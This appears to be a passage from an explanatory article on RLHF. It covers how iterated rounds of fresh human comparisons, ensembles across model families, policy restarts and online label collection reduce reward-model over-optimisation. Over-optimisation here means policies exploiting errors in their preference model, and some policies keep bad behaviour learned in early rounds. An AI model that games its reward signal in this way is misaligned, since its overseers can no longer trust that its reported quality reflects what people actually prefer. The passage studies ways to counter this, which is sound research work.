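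Few builders can pretrain five networks, but they can start from several public model families. However, Malik's group found that preference models trained policies poorly when they came from a different family than the policy. A cautious compromise is to train the policy against preference models from its own family and use the others to test it.

### Fresh comparisons

New human comparisons of the current policy's responses correct the preference model where it has started to fail, even when a whole ensemble shares the error, but they can't correct errors that annotators keep making. The most direct human evidence that collecting new comparisons works is still Bai's controlled test, in which crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with fresher data.

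In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a simulated human and a policy of 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected labels on the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained the preference model and trained the policy again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds.

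Two of their choices mattered most in practice. They trained each new preference model on the comparisons from all rounds, which worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. They also restarted the policy from its original version each time, which was the most robust option because a policy that had learned bad behaviour in an early round often failed to unlearn it later. Restarting discards the computation spent on the earlier policy but keeps the labels, which usually cost more. Bai's team had restarted its policies in the same way.

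The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also predicts diminishing returns from adding rounds. If a builder divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a fresh preference model for each, the final gain is β × d × log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers had not tested either assumption.

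Collecting comparisons continuously may be more efficient still. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the preference model and the policy as each batch of choices arrives. With Google's Gemma models, their method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional training on 200,000. It also uses estimates of the preference model's uncertainty to decide what to explore, so fresh comparisons alone may not explain the saving. By extrapolation, the team expects a thousandfold saving at a million labels.

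A tenfold saving doesn't contradict the bound from Aouad's team, because their proof assumes that the builder chooses all the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about the quality of the responses. Someone who collects comparisons from an improving policy instead chooses pairs that earlier labels have shown to be promising, a case the team leaves to future work.
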